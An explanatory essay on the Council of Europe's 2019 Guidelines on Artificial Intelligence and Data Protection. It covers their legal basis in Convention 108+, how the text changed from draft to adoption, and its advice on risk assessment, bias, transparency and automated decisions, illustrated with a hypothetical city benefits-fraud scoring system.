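# The Council of Europe's 2019 Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection

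## Where the Guidelines came from and what legal force they have

The Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection are a non-binding text of the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. A committee of states adopted them on 25 January 2019 to advise governments and the AI industry on applying an existing data protection treaty, Convention 108, to artificial intelligence. They contain 27 paragraphs on about five pages. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a booklet the Council of Europe published in November 2019, includes both the Guidelines and the expert report behind them.

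The Guidelines create no new rights or offences. Any legal weight they have comes from the treaty they are based on, which in January 2019 was partway through a revision that is still not complete.

### The treaty and its committee

Convention 108 opened for signature in Strasbourg on 28 January 1981. Its full title refers to the "automatic processing" of personal data, a term that meant mainframe files in 1981 and now covers most of what an AI system does with information about people. States outside Europe can join. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of a June 2026 meeting lists delegates from Argentina, Cabo Verde and Senegal alongside European delegates, and the chair came from Argentina's data protection authority.

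The treaty's Consultative Committee, known as T-PD, wrote the Guidelines, and that meeting was its fiftieth. The parties to the treaty appoint its members. Many work for national data protection authorities, such as Italy's Garante, and others for justice ministries, so those who negotiate a text in Strasbourg often later apply the law it concerns. The Committee interprets the treaty and issues guidance on it, but it cannot change the treaty and has no power over companies.

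Four terms recur throughout. The data subject is the person the data are about. The controller is whoever has decision-making power over the processing, alone or with others. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. A supervisory authority is the independent public body that enforces the law. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks patients by urgency, and the vendor runs it on its own servers. The patients are the data subjects, the hospital is the controller and the vendor is a processor. If the vendor decides to use the same records to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that use.

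The treaty places duties on controllers and, in some cases, processors. The Guidelines mostly address "AI developers, manufacturers and service providers". A firm that sells a finished model and never handles the buyer's data may be neither a controller nor a processor of those data. The Guidelines therefore apply further up the supply chain than the treaty does, but they are only advisory.

### The provisions underneath

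Convention 108+ is the 1981 treaty as amended by the Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018), which opened for signature on 10 October 2018. Three articles of Convention 108+ are the most relevant here.

Article 5 requires processing to be proportionate to a legitimate purpose and to strike a fair balance, at every stage, between the interests involved and the rights at stake. Processing also needs either the data subject's free, specific, informed and unambiguous consent or another legitimate basis in law. Controllers must collect data for explicit purposes, hold no more than those purposes require, keep the data accurate, and not store them in identifiable form for longer than necessary. The rule on purposes makes it harder to reuse data for AI. A hospital that collected records to treat patients, for example, cannot pass them to a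 software company for whatever use the company has in mind, although the treaty accepts research and statistics as compatible purposes if there are appropriate safeguards.

Article 9 sets out the rights of data subjects. Some have long been familiar in data protection, such as the right to obtain one's data in intelligible form or to have unlawfully processed data corrected or erased. Two others bear directly on AI. A person has the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. A person can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

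Article 10 requires controllers and, where applicable, processors to take appropriate measures to comply and to be able to demonstrate compliance, in particular to the supervisory authority. Before processing begins, they must examine its likely impact on data subjects' rights, then design it to prevent or minimise the risk of interference with those rights. They must also take technical and organisational measures at all later stages.

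The treaty binds states and does not apply to companies directly. States must have the necessary laws in force by the time they ratify it. A state may make exceptions by law to Article 9 and to part of Article 5, for example for national security or criminal investigations, if the exception is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. States may not make such exceptions to Article 10, but they may adapt it to the nature of the data, the type of processing and the size of the controller.

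### A treaty version not yet in force

The protocol enters into force once all parties to Convention 108 have consented to it. Since October 2023, five years after it opened for signature, the consent of 38 parties is also enough, but the protocol then binds only the states that have consented.

By June 2026 the protocol had 46 signatures and 34 ratifications, four short of the threshold. The latest ratification was Moldova's, on 15 May 2026. Ratification has slowed considerably. Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists nine ratifications between April and November 2023, two in March 2025 and then only Moldova's. The Council of Europe's monthly *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further ratifications in June, September, October or early November, so the total has probably stayed at 34. In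 the meantime, states may declare that they will apply the protocol provisionally, but this takes effect only towards other states that have made the same declaration.

The Guidelines thus rest partly on rules that states had agreed but not yet brought into force. Paragraph II.1, for instance, refers developers to Article 10.2, the duty to examine impact in advance. The protocol added that article, which had no equivalent in the 1981 treaty. In January 2019, therefore, a developer could have this duty only under national or other law. The same is true in late 2026, except where the protocol applies provisionally. In the interim, the advice is still useful to a state preparing to ratify, which has to write the relevant laws first and may want to know what they should achieve for AI. It is less useful to people in a country with no such laws and no plans to ratify.

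### From expert report to adopted text

The Guidelines began as a report by Alessandro Mantelero, associate professor of private law at the Polytechnic University of Turin. He limited the report to existing and near-future uses of AI, leaving out human-like AI and risks to humanity as a whole. The report takes much of its approach to risk from guidelines on big data that the Committee adopted in 2017.

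The first version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is dated 17 October, one week after the protocol opened for signature. A footnote described the draft as derived from Mantelero's report, and some passages follow Mantelero closely, such as paragraph I.4, which repeated almost word for word the claim that awareness of risk enables innovation and does not obstruct it. The revised *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) followed on 30 November. This version changed the footnote's wording to "follow and build on" and replaced the line about innovation with a plainer statement that a risk-aware approach is a necessary part of responsible innovation.

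The text also grew, from 23 paragraphs in October to 26 in November and 27 in January. The October draft addressed its practical advice only to "AI developers", and the Committee added manufacturers and service providers in November.

The Committee adopted the final version on 25 January 2019, 100 days after the date of the first draft, and published it on 28 January, Data Protection Day, the anniversary of Convention 108's opening for signature. The official announcement, the Council of Europe's *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019), does not report how states voted, and the printed text names only the adopting body and the date. Neither document mentions an objection or an abstention, but this is weak evidence that every state agreed, because such brief documents might not mention one. Convention 108+ provides for a four-fifths majority when the future committee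 gives opinions or recommendations, but that rule was not in force in 2019.

The announcement also makes the status of Mantelero's report unclear. It presents passages from the report, including the complaint that AI applications are "largely unregulated", as statements by the Committee. According to a disclaimer in the printed edition, however, the opinions are Mantelero's own and not necessarily the official policy of the Council of Europe. The report is good evidence of the material the drafters had available, but the Committee formally adopted only the Guidelines.

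### What the 27 paragraphs contain

After a short introduction come six paragraphs of general guidance, twelve for developers, manufacturers and service providers, and nine for legislators and policy makers.

The Guidelines define AI in a footnote, using a glossary on the Council of Europe's website. The definition describes AI as a set of sciences, theories and techniques for reproducing human cognitive abilities by machine. This would be a poor legal test, because it describes an ambition and doesn't help decide whether a particular credit-scoring program counts as AI. But the definition matters little, because the treaty covers any automated processing of personal data, so a controller gains nothing by arguing that its program is only statistics.

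Paragraph I.2 lists the "key elements" of an approach based on Convention 108+. The list changed considerably between October and January. Mantelero had proposed proportionality, responsibility, risk management, participation and transparency. The October draft kept all of these except participation, which the Guidelines cover elsewhere. Later versions added principles from the treaty.

| Principle in paragraph I.2 | Version in which it first appears | Closest provision of Convention 108+ |
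|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | November draft | Article 5(2) and (3) |
| Fairness | November draft | Article 5(4)(a) |
| Purpose specification | November draft | Article 5(4)(b) |
| Proportionality | October draft | Article 5(1) |
| Privacy by design and by default | Final text | Article 10(2) and (3) |
| Responsibility and demonstration of compliance | October draft (responsibility only) | Article 10(1) |
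| Transparency | October draft | Articles 5(4)(a) and 8 |
| Data security | Final text | Article 7 |
| Risk management | October draft | Article 10(2) |

The result is much closer to ordinary data protection law than the October version was. Oddly, its 27 paragraphs omit limits on how long a controller may keep data, although these limits are part of Article 5 and matter for anyone holding large training sets.

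The introduction also contains a savings clause, which forbids interpreting the Guidelines as precluding or limiting the European Convention on Human Rights or Convention 108. A company therefore cannot cite a soft phrase in the Guidelines to escape a binding duty. In the October draft, the clause referred to Convention 108 "as amended", a version not in force. From November onwards, it refers to Convention 108 itself, and a separate sentence adds that the Guidelines "take into account" the new safeguards of Convention 108+. With this more careful wording, the Committee avoided treating the revised treaty as if it already applied.

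The wording of paragraph I.1 also softened. Both drafts called the safeguarding of rights an "absolute pre-requisite" for AI development. The adopted text calls protecting human dignity and safeguarding rights "essential" when developing and adopting AI applications that may affect individuals and society. A developer who cannot meet a prerequisite should not go ahead, whereas "essential", though still strong, leaves more room to argue that a project may proceed with imperfect protections. The announcement of 30 January used an intermediate phrase, "essential pre-requisite".

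The Committee also changed "must" in the October draft to "should" elsewhere, including in the paragraph on the treaty's principles. The only "must" in the final 27 paragraphs is in paragraph I.5, which requires AI applications to respect data subjects' rights fully and at all times, especially the Article 9 rights already in the treaty.

### What a non-binding text can do

The Guidelines alone give no authority grounds to fine a company and no individual grounds to sue. They can still affect how binding law works. A supervisory authority deciding whether a controller properly examined a system's "likely impact" may look to the Guidelines for what a careful developer would have considered, because the phrase itself offers little guidance. Legislators and public buyers can copy from them, and a recommendation that a ministry writes into a contract binds the supplier like any other term. A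 non-binding text can also help prepare for a treaty, and the Council of Europe concluded a separate treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in 2024.

For most of these purposes, the text has to be specific enough to use. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, described the recommendations in the November draft in passing as "relatively general". That description also fits the final version, in which a company could follow paragraphs II.5 and III.5 in good faith and do very little. Under paragraph II.5, developers should "adequately" consider the risk of using data or models outside their original context, but the paragraph doesn't define what is adequate. Paragraph III.5 calls for consulting supervisory authorities when an application could "significantly impact" rights, but sets no threshold.

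In his report, Mantelero defends this reliance on broad principles. He argues that detailed legislation cannot react quickly enough to technical and social change, whereas people can reinterpret a broad principle as circumstances change. Principles also leave room for local conditions, which matters more in the Council of Europe than in the EU because its members have more varied legal cultures, and because the effects of AI depend partly on the values of the place where it is used. Mantelero adds that sector-specific questions, such as those in employment or criminal justice, need separate treatment.

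The history of Convention 108+ supports the point about speed, at least for treaties. Eight years after opening for signature, it is still not in force, and any technical detail fixed in it in 2018 would now be badly out of date. The argument is weaker for guidelines, which need no ratification. The Committee took these from first draft to adoption in 100 days, and a text this easy to replace is the best place for any detail. The point about local conditions is stronger, since a single rule on predictive policing, for example, would have to work in dozens of court systems. Even so, the Committee could have included a non-binding worked example of an acceptable risk assessment. A small supervisory authority with few technical staff would probably have found that more useful than a longer list of principles.

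## What developers and buyers should do before a system is used

A hypothetical city receives 40,000 housing benefit claims a year and has enough staff to check 2,000 of them for fraud. It wants software that ranks the claims so that officers can check the most suspicious ones first. A vendor offers a model it developed using another city's past claims. The city would run the model on its own servers, so it would be the controller and the vendor would never handle its claimants' data.

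Most of the advice in the Guidelines applies before the software ranks any claims, but the paragraphs aren't in the order in which the city would need them. For example, the paragraph on public contracts is in the part for legislators, although the city has to write its contract early on.

### The risk test inherited from 2017

Paragraph II.1 calls for a "values-oriented approach" to design, and paragraph I.4 indicates the range of values an assessment should consider: human rights, the functioning of democracies, and social and ethical values. For the assessment method, paragraph I.4 refers to the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017), the Committee's earlier text on big data (very large datasets and the software that finds patterns in them).

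Under the 2017 text, a controller first identifies and evaluates the risks of each processing activity, including discrimination and wider social effects. It then develops measures to mitigate those risks and monitors whether they work. People with legal, social, ethical and technical knowledge should do the assessment. The controller documents it, reviews it regularly and publishes the results, putting any legally protected secrets in an annex that only supervisory authorities may see. An authority considering a penalty should take the controller's measures into account, which gives the controller an incentive to do this well.

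Mantelero (2017), in *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values*, calls this a Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment. He contrasts it with assessments under EU law, which he thinks focus mainly on data security and data quality. In the benefits case, a narrow assessment would check whether the claim records are accurate and secure. The wider one would also cover whether fear of an investigation might stop people in some districts from claiming money they are entitled to.

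The values come in three layers, each more specific than the last:

1. International human rights charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, supply the common values. For the city these include private life and freedom from discrimination.
2. The community concerned has its own accepted values and social interests. Residents may think it unfair, for example, to check benefit claimants far more closely than taxpayers.
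3. An ethics committee identifies the values to protect in one particular use of data. It might conclude that nobody should lose a payment because of a score alone.

The second layer is the hardest to apply. Claimants and other residents may disagree about fraud checks, and the 2017 text doesn't settle whose view represents the community. A majority may favour treatment that the first layer rules out. The third layer could help, but it is optional. A controller "could" set up a committee if the assessment shows a high impact on ethical values. The *D4.1 PESIA first report* (2020), which develops the same model further, still treats defining the values as the main challenge.

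When the Committee consulted its 50 voting members in writing on the 2017 text, Germany and Ireland objected, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained. The footnote that records this gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether the ethical test was the reason. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains the reactions of six states to the October draft. Germany rewrote much of that draft but left the paragraph on "collective social and ethical values" unchanged, so it seems to have accepted the idea by then.

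De Hert and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Framing Big Data in the Council of Europe and the EU*, note that the 2019 text is much shorter than its predecessor and does little to explain why it was needed. This is a practical problem for risk assessment because the 2019 Guidelines don't repeat the earlier instructions on documenting, reviewing and publishing an assessment. A city official who reads only the newer text will miss most of the procedure.

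### What precaution requires

According to Mantelero, the precautionary approach applies when a new application of technology may create risks for individuals and society that "cannot be exactly calculated or quantified in advance". In 2017 the Committee recommended this approach to states when they regulate big data, and asked controllers for "preventive policies". Paragraph II.2 of the 2019 Guidelines recommends it directly to developers, manufacturers and service providers. They should assess the possible adverse consequences for human rights and take "appropriate risk prevention and mitigation measures" in response.

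The paragraph was stricter in both drafts, and it was not the only one that changed.

| Step (paragraph in the final text) | October draft | November draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess harm and take precautions (II.2) | "have to" | "have to" | "should" |
| Design against bias and harm to rights (II.3) | "have to" | "shall" | "should" |
| Assess and reduce data (II.4) | "it is important to" | "shall" | "should" |
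| Use expert committees (II.6) | "should" | "may" | "are encouraged to" |
| Involve affected people in the assessment (II.7) | "should be adopted" | "should be considered" | "should be encouraged" |
| Put duties into public contracts (III.2) | "could" | "should" | "should" |

Replacing "have to" with "should" did not change the text's direct legal force, but it may reduce the indirect influence that de Hert and Papakonstantinou attribute to official guidance, because an authority could more easily have cited "have to" as a minimum standard.

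The addition of "mitigation" is a more substantial change. Both drafts mentioned only prevention, and Mantelero wrote in a report for the Council of Europe that precaution requires policies to prevent risk "rather than a mere reduction of harm". Suppose the city stops payments to flagged claimants while officers investigate. It could mitigate the harm by repaying innocent people with interest, or prevent it by continuing to pay until an officer finds evidence of fraud. Only continued payment helps a tenant facing eviction, but the final wording allows the city to choose either because it does not put prevention first.

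The change weakens the text less than it seems to. The same report elsewhere describes risk management as measures to "prevent or mitigate" harm, so Mantelero did not use the strict version throughout. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) also requires controllers to design processing so as to "prevent or minimise" risk. The final paragraph is also wider than the drafts, because it covers "possible" consequences and no longer limits the assessment to the rights of data subjects. The assessment therefore includes a claimant's children even if the system holds no data about them.

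On balance, the edits slightly weakened the paragraph. A larger problem is that all three versions omit what a developer should do when it cannot estimate a risk at all, which is the situation precaution is meant for. They contain no instruction to stop, to run a small trial first or to prove that the system is safe.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2018) on the protocol amending the treaty, proportionality already applies when a controller is deciding whether to process data at all. Mantelero's report likewise recommends that public bodies critically assess whether they need a proposed AI system. The city should therefore compare the software with random checks or a short list of warning signs before asking how to make the software safer.

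### Designing against bias

Paragraph II.3 calls for human rights by design, which means building human rights protection into every phase of data processing, starting with data collection. The explanatory report adds that data protection by design covers work and management processes as well as technology. For the city, this includes what officers see on screen, how much time they have for each case and whether a high score triggers anything automatically.

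Under the Guidelines, developers should avoid "any potential biases", including hidden and unintentional ones. Mantelero's report for the Council of Europe lists several sources of bias: the methods used to measure and clean data, past discrimination, the under-representation of some groups, the choice of data sources, and the analyst's expectations. Its best-known example is a recruitment tool at Amazon. The company trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and by 2015 had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Fraud records can be biased too, because they contain only the fraud that officers found, which depends on where they looked. If officers checked migrants more often, a model trained on their records will learn to treat migrants' claims as suspicious.

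The 2017 text has two useful instructions that the 2019 text leaves out. Controllers should test a design through simulations on a limited amount of data before using it on a larger scale. They should also avoid, as far as possible, using ordinary data to infer sensitive information. Even if the vendor deletes the ethnicity field, a claimant's postcode may reveal their ethnic origin well enough for the system to discriminate.

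Nobody can avoid every bias, however, and some definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose group A and group B each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 in group A and 50 in group B are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraud in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims in both. In group A it flags 80 fraudulent and 90 honest claims, so 47% of its flags are right. In group B it flags 40 fraudulent and 95 honest claims, so only 30% are right. Honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flagged person in group B is less likely to have committed fraud. The Guidelines don't indicate which kind of equality the city should choose.

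More recent guidance is closer to what an engineer needs. In its guidance on AI risks, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, lists specific risks to fairness, accuracy, data minimisation and security, and pairs each with technical measures (EDPS, 2025).

A vendor may reply that case officers are biased and make mistakes too, so a model only has to do better than they do. Mantelero's report gives four reasons for rejecting this comparison:

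- Software applies the same flaw to everyone in similar circumstances, whereas a human error affects one case.
- AI has higher error rates than people in most complicated decisions, although it matches or beats them in fields such as image labelling.
- Society accepts and excuses human errors differently from those of machines.
- Counting total harm ignores who suffers it, under what conditions and how severely. Such counting also conflicts with precaution, which aims at preventing risk.

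The fourth reason is the most convincing. Suppose officers wrongly investigate 500 people from all over the city, while using the software leads to 400 wrongful investigations, mostly of single mothers in two districts. The lower total doesn't by itself make the software better. The first reason is sound but incomplete, since a bad office rule can also affect thousands of people, and a flaw in software may be easier to correct everywhere at once. The second was about the systems of 2018 and is now out of date. Whether a model makes more mistakes than officers needs to be measured in each case. The third explains why the public might resist a system, but it doesn't show that the system does more harm. Together, the reasons show that a lower error rate doesn't excuse bias, but not that the city should keep its old procedure, which needs the same scrutiny.

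### How much data, and from where

Under paragraph II.4, developers should critically assess the quality, nature, origin and amount of the personal data they use, and cut whatever is unnecessary, redundant or marginal. Mantelero largely concedes the objection that machine learning needs large datasets, accepting in a report for the Council of Europe that "only a certain degree of minimisation is possible".

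The explanatory report says that "not excessive" refers to the quality of data as well as the quantity, and that a controller should use personal data only if other information could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The vendor may need many past claims without needing claimants' medical notes or their children's names. It could start with a few fields and measure the model's accuracy, then add another field and keep it only if the gain in accuracy is worth the intrusion.

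Both drafts of the Guidelines included a version of a procedure in which developers would start with "a restricted amount of training data" and monitor accuracy as they added more. Mantelero took the idea from Norway's data protection authority. The Committee kept the monitoring but deleted the restricted start, which was the most practical instruction in the paragraph.

Timing matters because data is difficult to remove later. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) discusses draft guidelines on web scraping that the EU's data protection authorities published for consultation in July 2026. It says the draft acknowledges that a model cannot currently unlearn what it has learned easily, and that a controller may not always know what it has collected. Mantelero's report mentions algorithms that gradually forget old data, but warns that they could make past decisions harder to explain.

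Minimisation can also work against fairness. A smaller dataset may contain too few members of a minority for the vendor to notice that the model works badly for them, and without any data on ethnicity it is hard to test for ethnic discrimination. The Guidelines recommend minimising data and reducing bias but do not discuss this tension. One solution would be to keep sensitive data separately, for testing only, with strict limits on access.

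Paragraph II.4 suggests synthetic data as another way to use less personal data. Switzerland asked for a definition, and the November draft added a footnote saying that synthetic data comes from a data model built on real data and should be representative of the original, so someone still has to process real records first. Representative data will also reproduce the old pattern of investigations, so synthetic claims would do more to protect past claimants' privacy than to protect future claimants from bias. Under the 2017 text, data protection principles still apply as long as anyone can re-identify people from the data.

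Paragraph II.5 deals with context, and footnotes distinguish two dangers. De-contextualised data leave out information about the situation in which people will use the system. A de-contextualised model is designed for one application but used for another. Mantelero's example is PredPol, an algorithm originally designed to predict earthquakes and later used to identify crime hotspots and help assign police officers. The report adds a third danger, models trained on historical data from a different population.

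The vendor's model was developed in one city and may be less accurate in another. If the first city had many students and the second has many seasonal workers, an income that changes every month might have been a sign of fraud in the first but be normal in the second. The second city could test the model on several years of its own closed cases before relying on it. It could also have officers check a random sample of claims, because past cases alone would not reveal fraud that nobody looked for. The Guidelines require neither test, and they leave developers to decide how different a new setting must be before a model needs retraining.

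### Whom to consult

Paragraph II.6 encourages developers to set up and consult independent committees of experts from various fields. Mantelero argues that AI designers may be less aware of the social consequences of their choices, and that a mixed committee may notice biases connected with who the designers are. Committees matter most where openness is difficult, as in crime detection. For example, publishing every warning sign used in fraud checks would help people evade the checks.

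A committee that the vendor selects and pays may not be very independent. The Council of Europe's October draft would have let supervisory authorities scrutinise company committees when shortcomings in their independence, abilities or decisions affected data processing. Germany's version left that paragraph blank, while Switzerland wanted the committees to be independent. Paragraph III.7 of the final Guidelines calls only for "appropriate mechanisms" to ensure independence, without specifying who should provide them. The city would be safer appointing its own committee or, for a simpler system, a single outside expert, an option Mantelero also mentions.

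Experts can't replace the people affected, so paragraph II.7 favours risk assessments that actively involve affected individuals and groups. A claimants' association, for example, might know why seasonal workers submit corrections so often, while the vendor and a professor of ethics likely would not. The wording on such assessments changed from "should be adopted" in the October draft to "considered" in the November draft, as Germany had proposed, and then to "encouraged" in the final text. The city could comply with the final wording by holding one meeting and ignoring everything it heard. Mantelero's report is firmer on responsibility, stating that decision-makers cannot use participation to evade it.

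The last consultation, under paragraph III.5, is with the supervisory authority and should take place when an application could significantly affect human rights. Council of Europe records show that Estonia proposed a narrower rule, which the Committee did not adopt. Controllers would have sought advice only about significant impacts that they could not mitigate with available technology at a reasonable cost. Under the adopted rule, the authority can influence the choice of safeguards instead of hearing only about the remaining risks, but it may also receive far more requests than a small office can answer.

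The Committee also moved the task of consulting the authority from controllers, who had it in both drafts, to developers, manufacturers and service providers. The vendor should therefore consult the authority, but paragraph III.5 no longer covers the city, which knows how officers will use the scores. The 2017 text still advises controllers to consult. Article 15 of Convention 108+ also requires states to ensure that the authority is consulted on proposed administrative measures that provide for the processing of personal data. This may cover the city's scheme, depending on how it is adopted.

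### Closing a gap through the contract

Article 10 of the Council of Europe's Convention 108+ places the duty to examine risks on controllers and, where applicable, processors. The explanatory report says only that developers "could assist". The vendor may still have a duty, depending on how it made the model. PANELFIT's *General exposition*, an introduction to guidance on AI under EU data protection law, points out that developers become controllers as soon as they start processing personal data. The vendor trained its model on another city's claims, so it probably became a controller for that training.

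This closes only part of the gap. The vendor's duty would cover the training and the people whose records were used for it, but would not clearly extend to the 40,000 claims in the buyer's city. A company that only resells the model, or that trained it on truly anonymous data, might have no duty. The city does have one, but it may not know what data the model was trained on or where it fails. The Guidelines sensibly address this by recommending that the vendor assess its product too, but they are not binding.

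Under paragraph III.2, public procurement should impose specific duties on suppliers: transparency, prior assessment and "algorithm vigilance", meaning continued monitoring once the system is in use. The Committee changed "could" in the October draft to "should" in November, and kept "should" in the final text. In its contract, a city buying a system could require the vendor to disclose the origin of its training data, hand over its test results for different groups and allow an independent auditor to examine the model. The city would have to negotiate these terms before signing, when the vendor has more reason to accept them.

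Trade secrets are the likely obstacle to examining a system. Germany asked for adequate protection of business secrets, and the final paragraph applies "without prejudice to confidentiality safeguarded by law". Mantelero's report suggests contractual exceptions to secrecy so that audits are possible. Such an exception is compatible with the final paragraph if the vendor agrees to it, because a company can usually choose to share its own secrets. If the vendor refuses, the city has to decide whether it can still examine the system's impact properly, and the Guidelines don't advise it to buy elsewhere.

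Paragraph III.1 adds that codes of conduct and certification can increase trust. A certificate might spare the city some technical tests, but it could not cover local claimants or how officers treat a high score. The advice on contracts in paragraph III.2 applies only to public procurement, though a bank that bought similar software to rank its customers could demand the same terms.

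## What people can demand and who keeps watch once a system is in use

Suppose the city in the benefits example buys the software, which ranks Marta's claim 1,140th, among the 2,000 that officers can check. Marta cleans hotel rooms in summer and has little work in winter, so she has corrected her declared income several times this year. The city stops her payments until an officer checks her claim, and its letter to her mentions only a "review".

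The Council of Europe's October draft already protected data subjects' rights in general terms. In the final text, the Committee added "at all times" and a reference to Article 9 of Convention 108+ to paragraph I.5. The phrase "at all times" suits software because a vendor can change a model long after a city has assessed it.

### Finding out about the software

Paragraph II.11 gives data subjects notice if they "interact with an AI application". This covers people who use a chatbot, but Marta only filled in a form, and the software ranked her claim later without any contact with her. The October draft would have covered her, because it entitled people to know which AI applications were in use. The November draft added the words about interaction and kept the wider entitlement, which the Committee then removed. The final rule is therefore weakest for people, such as job applicants and borrowers,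 who are assessed by software they don't interact with.

Convention 108+ fills part of this gap. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the amending protocol, a controller must tell people, without being asked, why and on what legal basis it processes their data, which categories of data it uses, who receives them and how to exercise their rights. The controller must also provide any other information needed for fair processing, which may include the reasoning behind the processing. So the city should probably mention the software in its letter. States may allow exceptions, and the city might want one to avoid helping fraudsters, but just knowing that a ranking exists wouldn't help anyone much to avoid a check.

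### Getting the reasons

Paragraph II.11 also includes a right for people to obtain information on the reasoning behind AI processing "applied to them", including its consequences. The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, where people should be entitled to know the logic behind the processing of their data.

The words "applied to them" are new in the final text. They tie the right to one person's case, so a claimants' association could not use it to ask how the software treats seasonal workers as a group. Mantelero had pointed out this weakness in a footnote to his report for the Council of Europe: rights to an explanation concern specific people and do not address collective issues.

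The report distinguishes several kinds of transparency, and each would give Marta something different.

| What the city discloses | What Marta learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses AI | Software selected her claim | She can't judge whether the selection was fair |
| Types of input and output | The model turns income, corrections and address into a rank | She doesn't know what counted against her |
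| Variables and their weights | Which facts raised her score, and by how much | Complex models are hard to describe this way, and fraudsters could use the details |
| Structure of the algorithm | How the model calculates scores | Trade secrets, and few people could understand it |
| Training data | Whose past claims the model learned from | Other claimants' privacy |

Mantelero thinks a general statement that AI is being used does little to counter unfair processing, and he sees serious obstacles to disclosing the algorithm itself. He therefore favours disclosing its logic, though he accepts that this can mean anything from listing the types of input to giving the weight of each variable.

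Suppose the model adds 30 points for income that varies from month to month, 25 for more than three corrections and 10 for a recent change of address, and officers check claims that score 60 or more. All three apply to Marta, so she has 65 points. If she knows only which factors the model uses, she has nothing specific to dispute. Knowing the weights would let her reply that the city itself tells seasonal workers to correct their income, and that without the 25 points for corrections she would have scored 40 and not been checked. She would also need to know the cut-off, which depends on how many officers the city employs.

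Many models are much harder to explain. Mantelero's report mentions deep learning and systems that don't always give the same output for the same input. It discusses letting people try different inputs as one remedy, but this could mislead them about which inputs matter. Marta might see her rank fall when she removes the corrections, although her rank depended on the corrections combined with hotel work.

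Updates also cause difficulty, because a disclosure describes a model at one moment. If the vendor retrains the model in May, an explanation written in June may not apply to a decision made in April. The city could solve this by keeping the model version and the data used for each decision, but the Guidelines don't recommend doing so.

Scrutinising a system also takes time and skill, which Marta may not have when her rent is due. Under paragraph III.9, policy makers should invest in digital literacy, encourage training for developers and support research on AI that respects human rights. A literacy course would do little to prepare her to examine a fraud model. A welfare adviser with some technical training would help her more, but the paragraph doesn't mention advisers.

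Mantelero still wants more transparency, especially in the public sector. He suggests that a body that cannot explain a model's logic may at least be able to explain why it chose such a complex tool. This is a useful test for the city, which has little reason to use the complex model if a points system that Marta could check would find almost as much fraud.

### When an officer always agrees

Neither draft had a paragraph on automated decisions. Under paragraph II.8 of the final text, all products and services should be designed to ensure people's Article 9 right to have their views considered in any significant decision based solely on automated processing. The vendor could do this by giving officers a place to record Marta's explanation and by preventing the software from stopping a payment before someone has read it.

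This right still allows fully automated decisions. EU law is stricter. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reads a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, as confirming that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits such decisions in principle, subject to exceptions and safeguards. Under a prohibition, the city needs an exception before it starts, whether or not Marta complains. She may have to speak up first under paragraph II.8, which doesn't specify whether the city must hear her before it stops the money.

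The word "solely" leaves a bigger gap. Suppose an officer receives 50 names each morning, opens each file for ten seconds and approves every suspension. A human took part, so the decision wasn't literally "solely" automated, but nobody thought about Marta's case. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap in EU law. De Cooman analyses the ruling in terms of nominal and effective human oversight, and explains that a credit score can itself be a decision under the GDPR when a bank delegates the assessment to a scoring company and bases its own decision on the score. By similar reasoning, Marta's rank would be the decision if officers always acted on it. The ruling doesn't interpret Convention 108, but a supervisory authority could use the same argument.

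Mantelero's report offers a better test than "solely" by asking whether the human decision-maker has "effective freedom" to disagree. Results based on mathematics look objective and are hard to check, and junior staff may fear punishment for ignoring them. An officer who wrongly suspends Marta can blame the software, but may have to explain to a manager after clearing a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent.

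Paragraph III.4 therefore calls for preserving people's freedom not to rely on AI recommendations. Both drafts referred to fears of "potential liability", whereas the final text has the vaguer "fears of challenging decisions". Fear of liability is a problem the city could fix by promising not to discipline officers for reasonable disagreement. But the final text is more generous than the 2017 guidelines on big data, which allowed this freedom only "on the basis of reasonable arguments". The Committee did not repeat that condition.

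Researchers can measure how often officials disagree with software. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at Sweden's employment service in 2022. An algorithm used 26 inputs to predict whether jobseekers would find work within six months, and recommended either independent job search or a programme such as coaching or training. On average, caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. Jobseekers chose a time slot but not a caseworker, so they were assigned almost at random, and differences between caseworkers are unlikely to reflect differences in their clients.

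That figure is approximate because the data had no single record of each caseworker's decision. Rambjer inferred the decisions partly from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months, so some apparent overrides may be cases where the caseworker agreed with the algorithm but the programme never began. Caseworkers were also freer to disagree in some directions than in others. They needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance against the recommendation, and had to record a reason for moving someone out of it. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether staff agreed with the software or found it too much trouble to disagree.

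Disagreeing with an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions either. Only 20% of the Swedish caseworkers beat the algorithm at identifying people who would find work without help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

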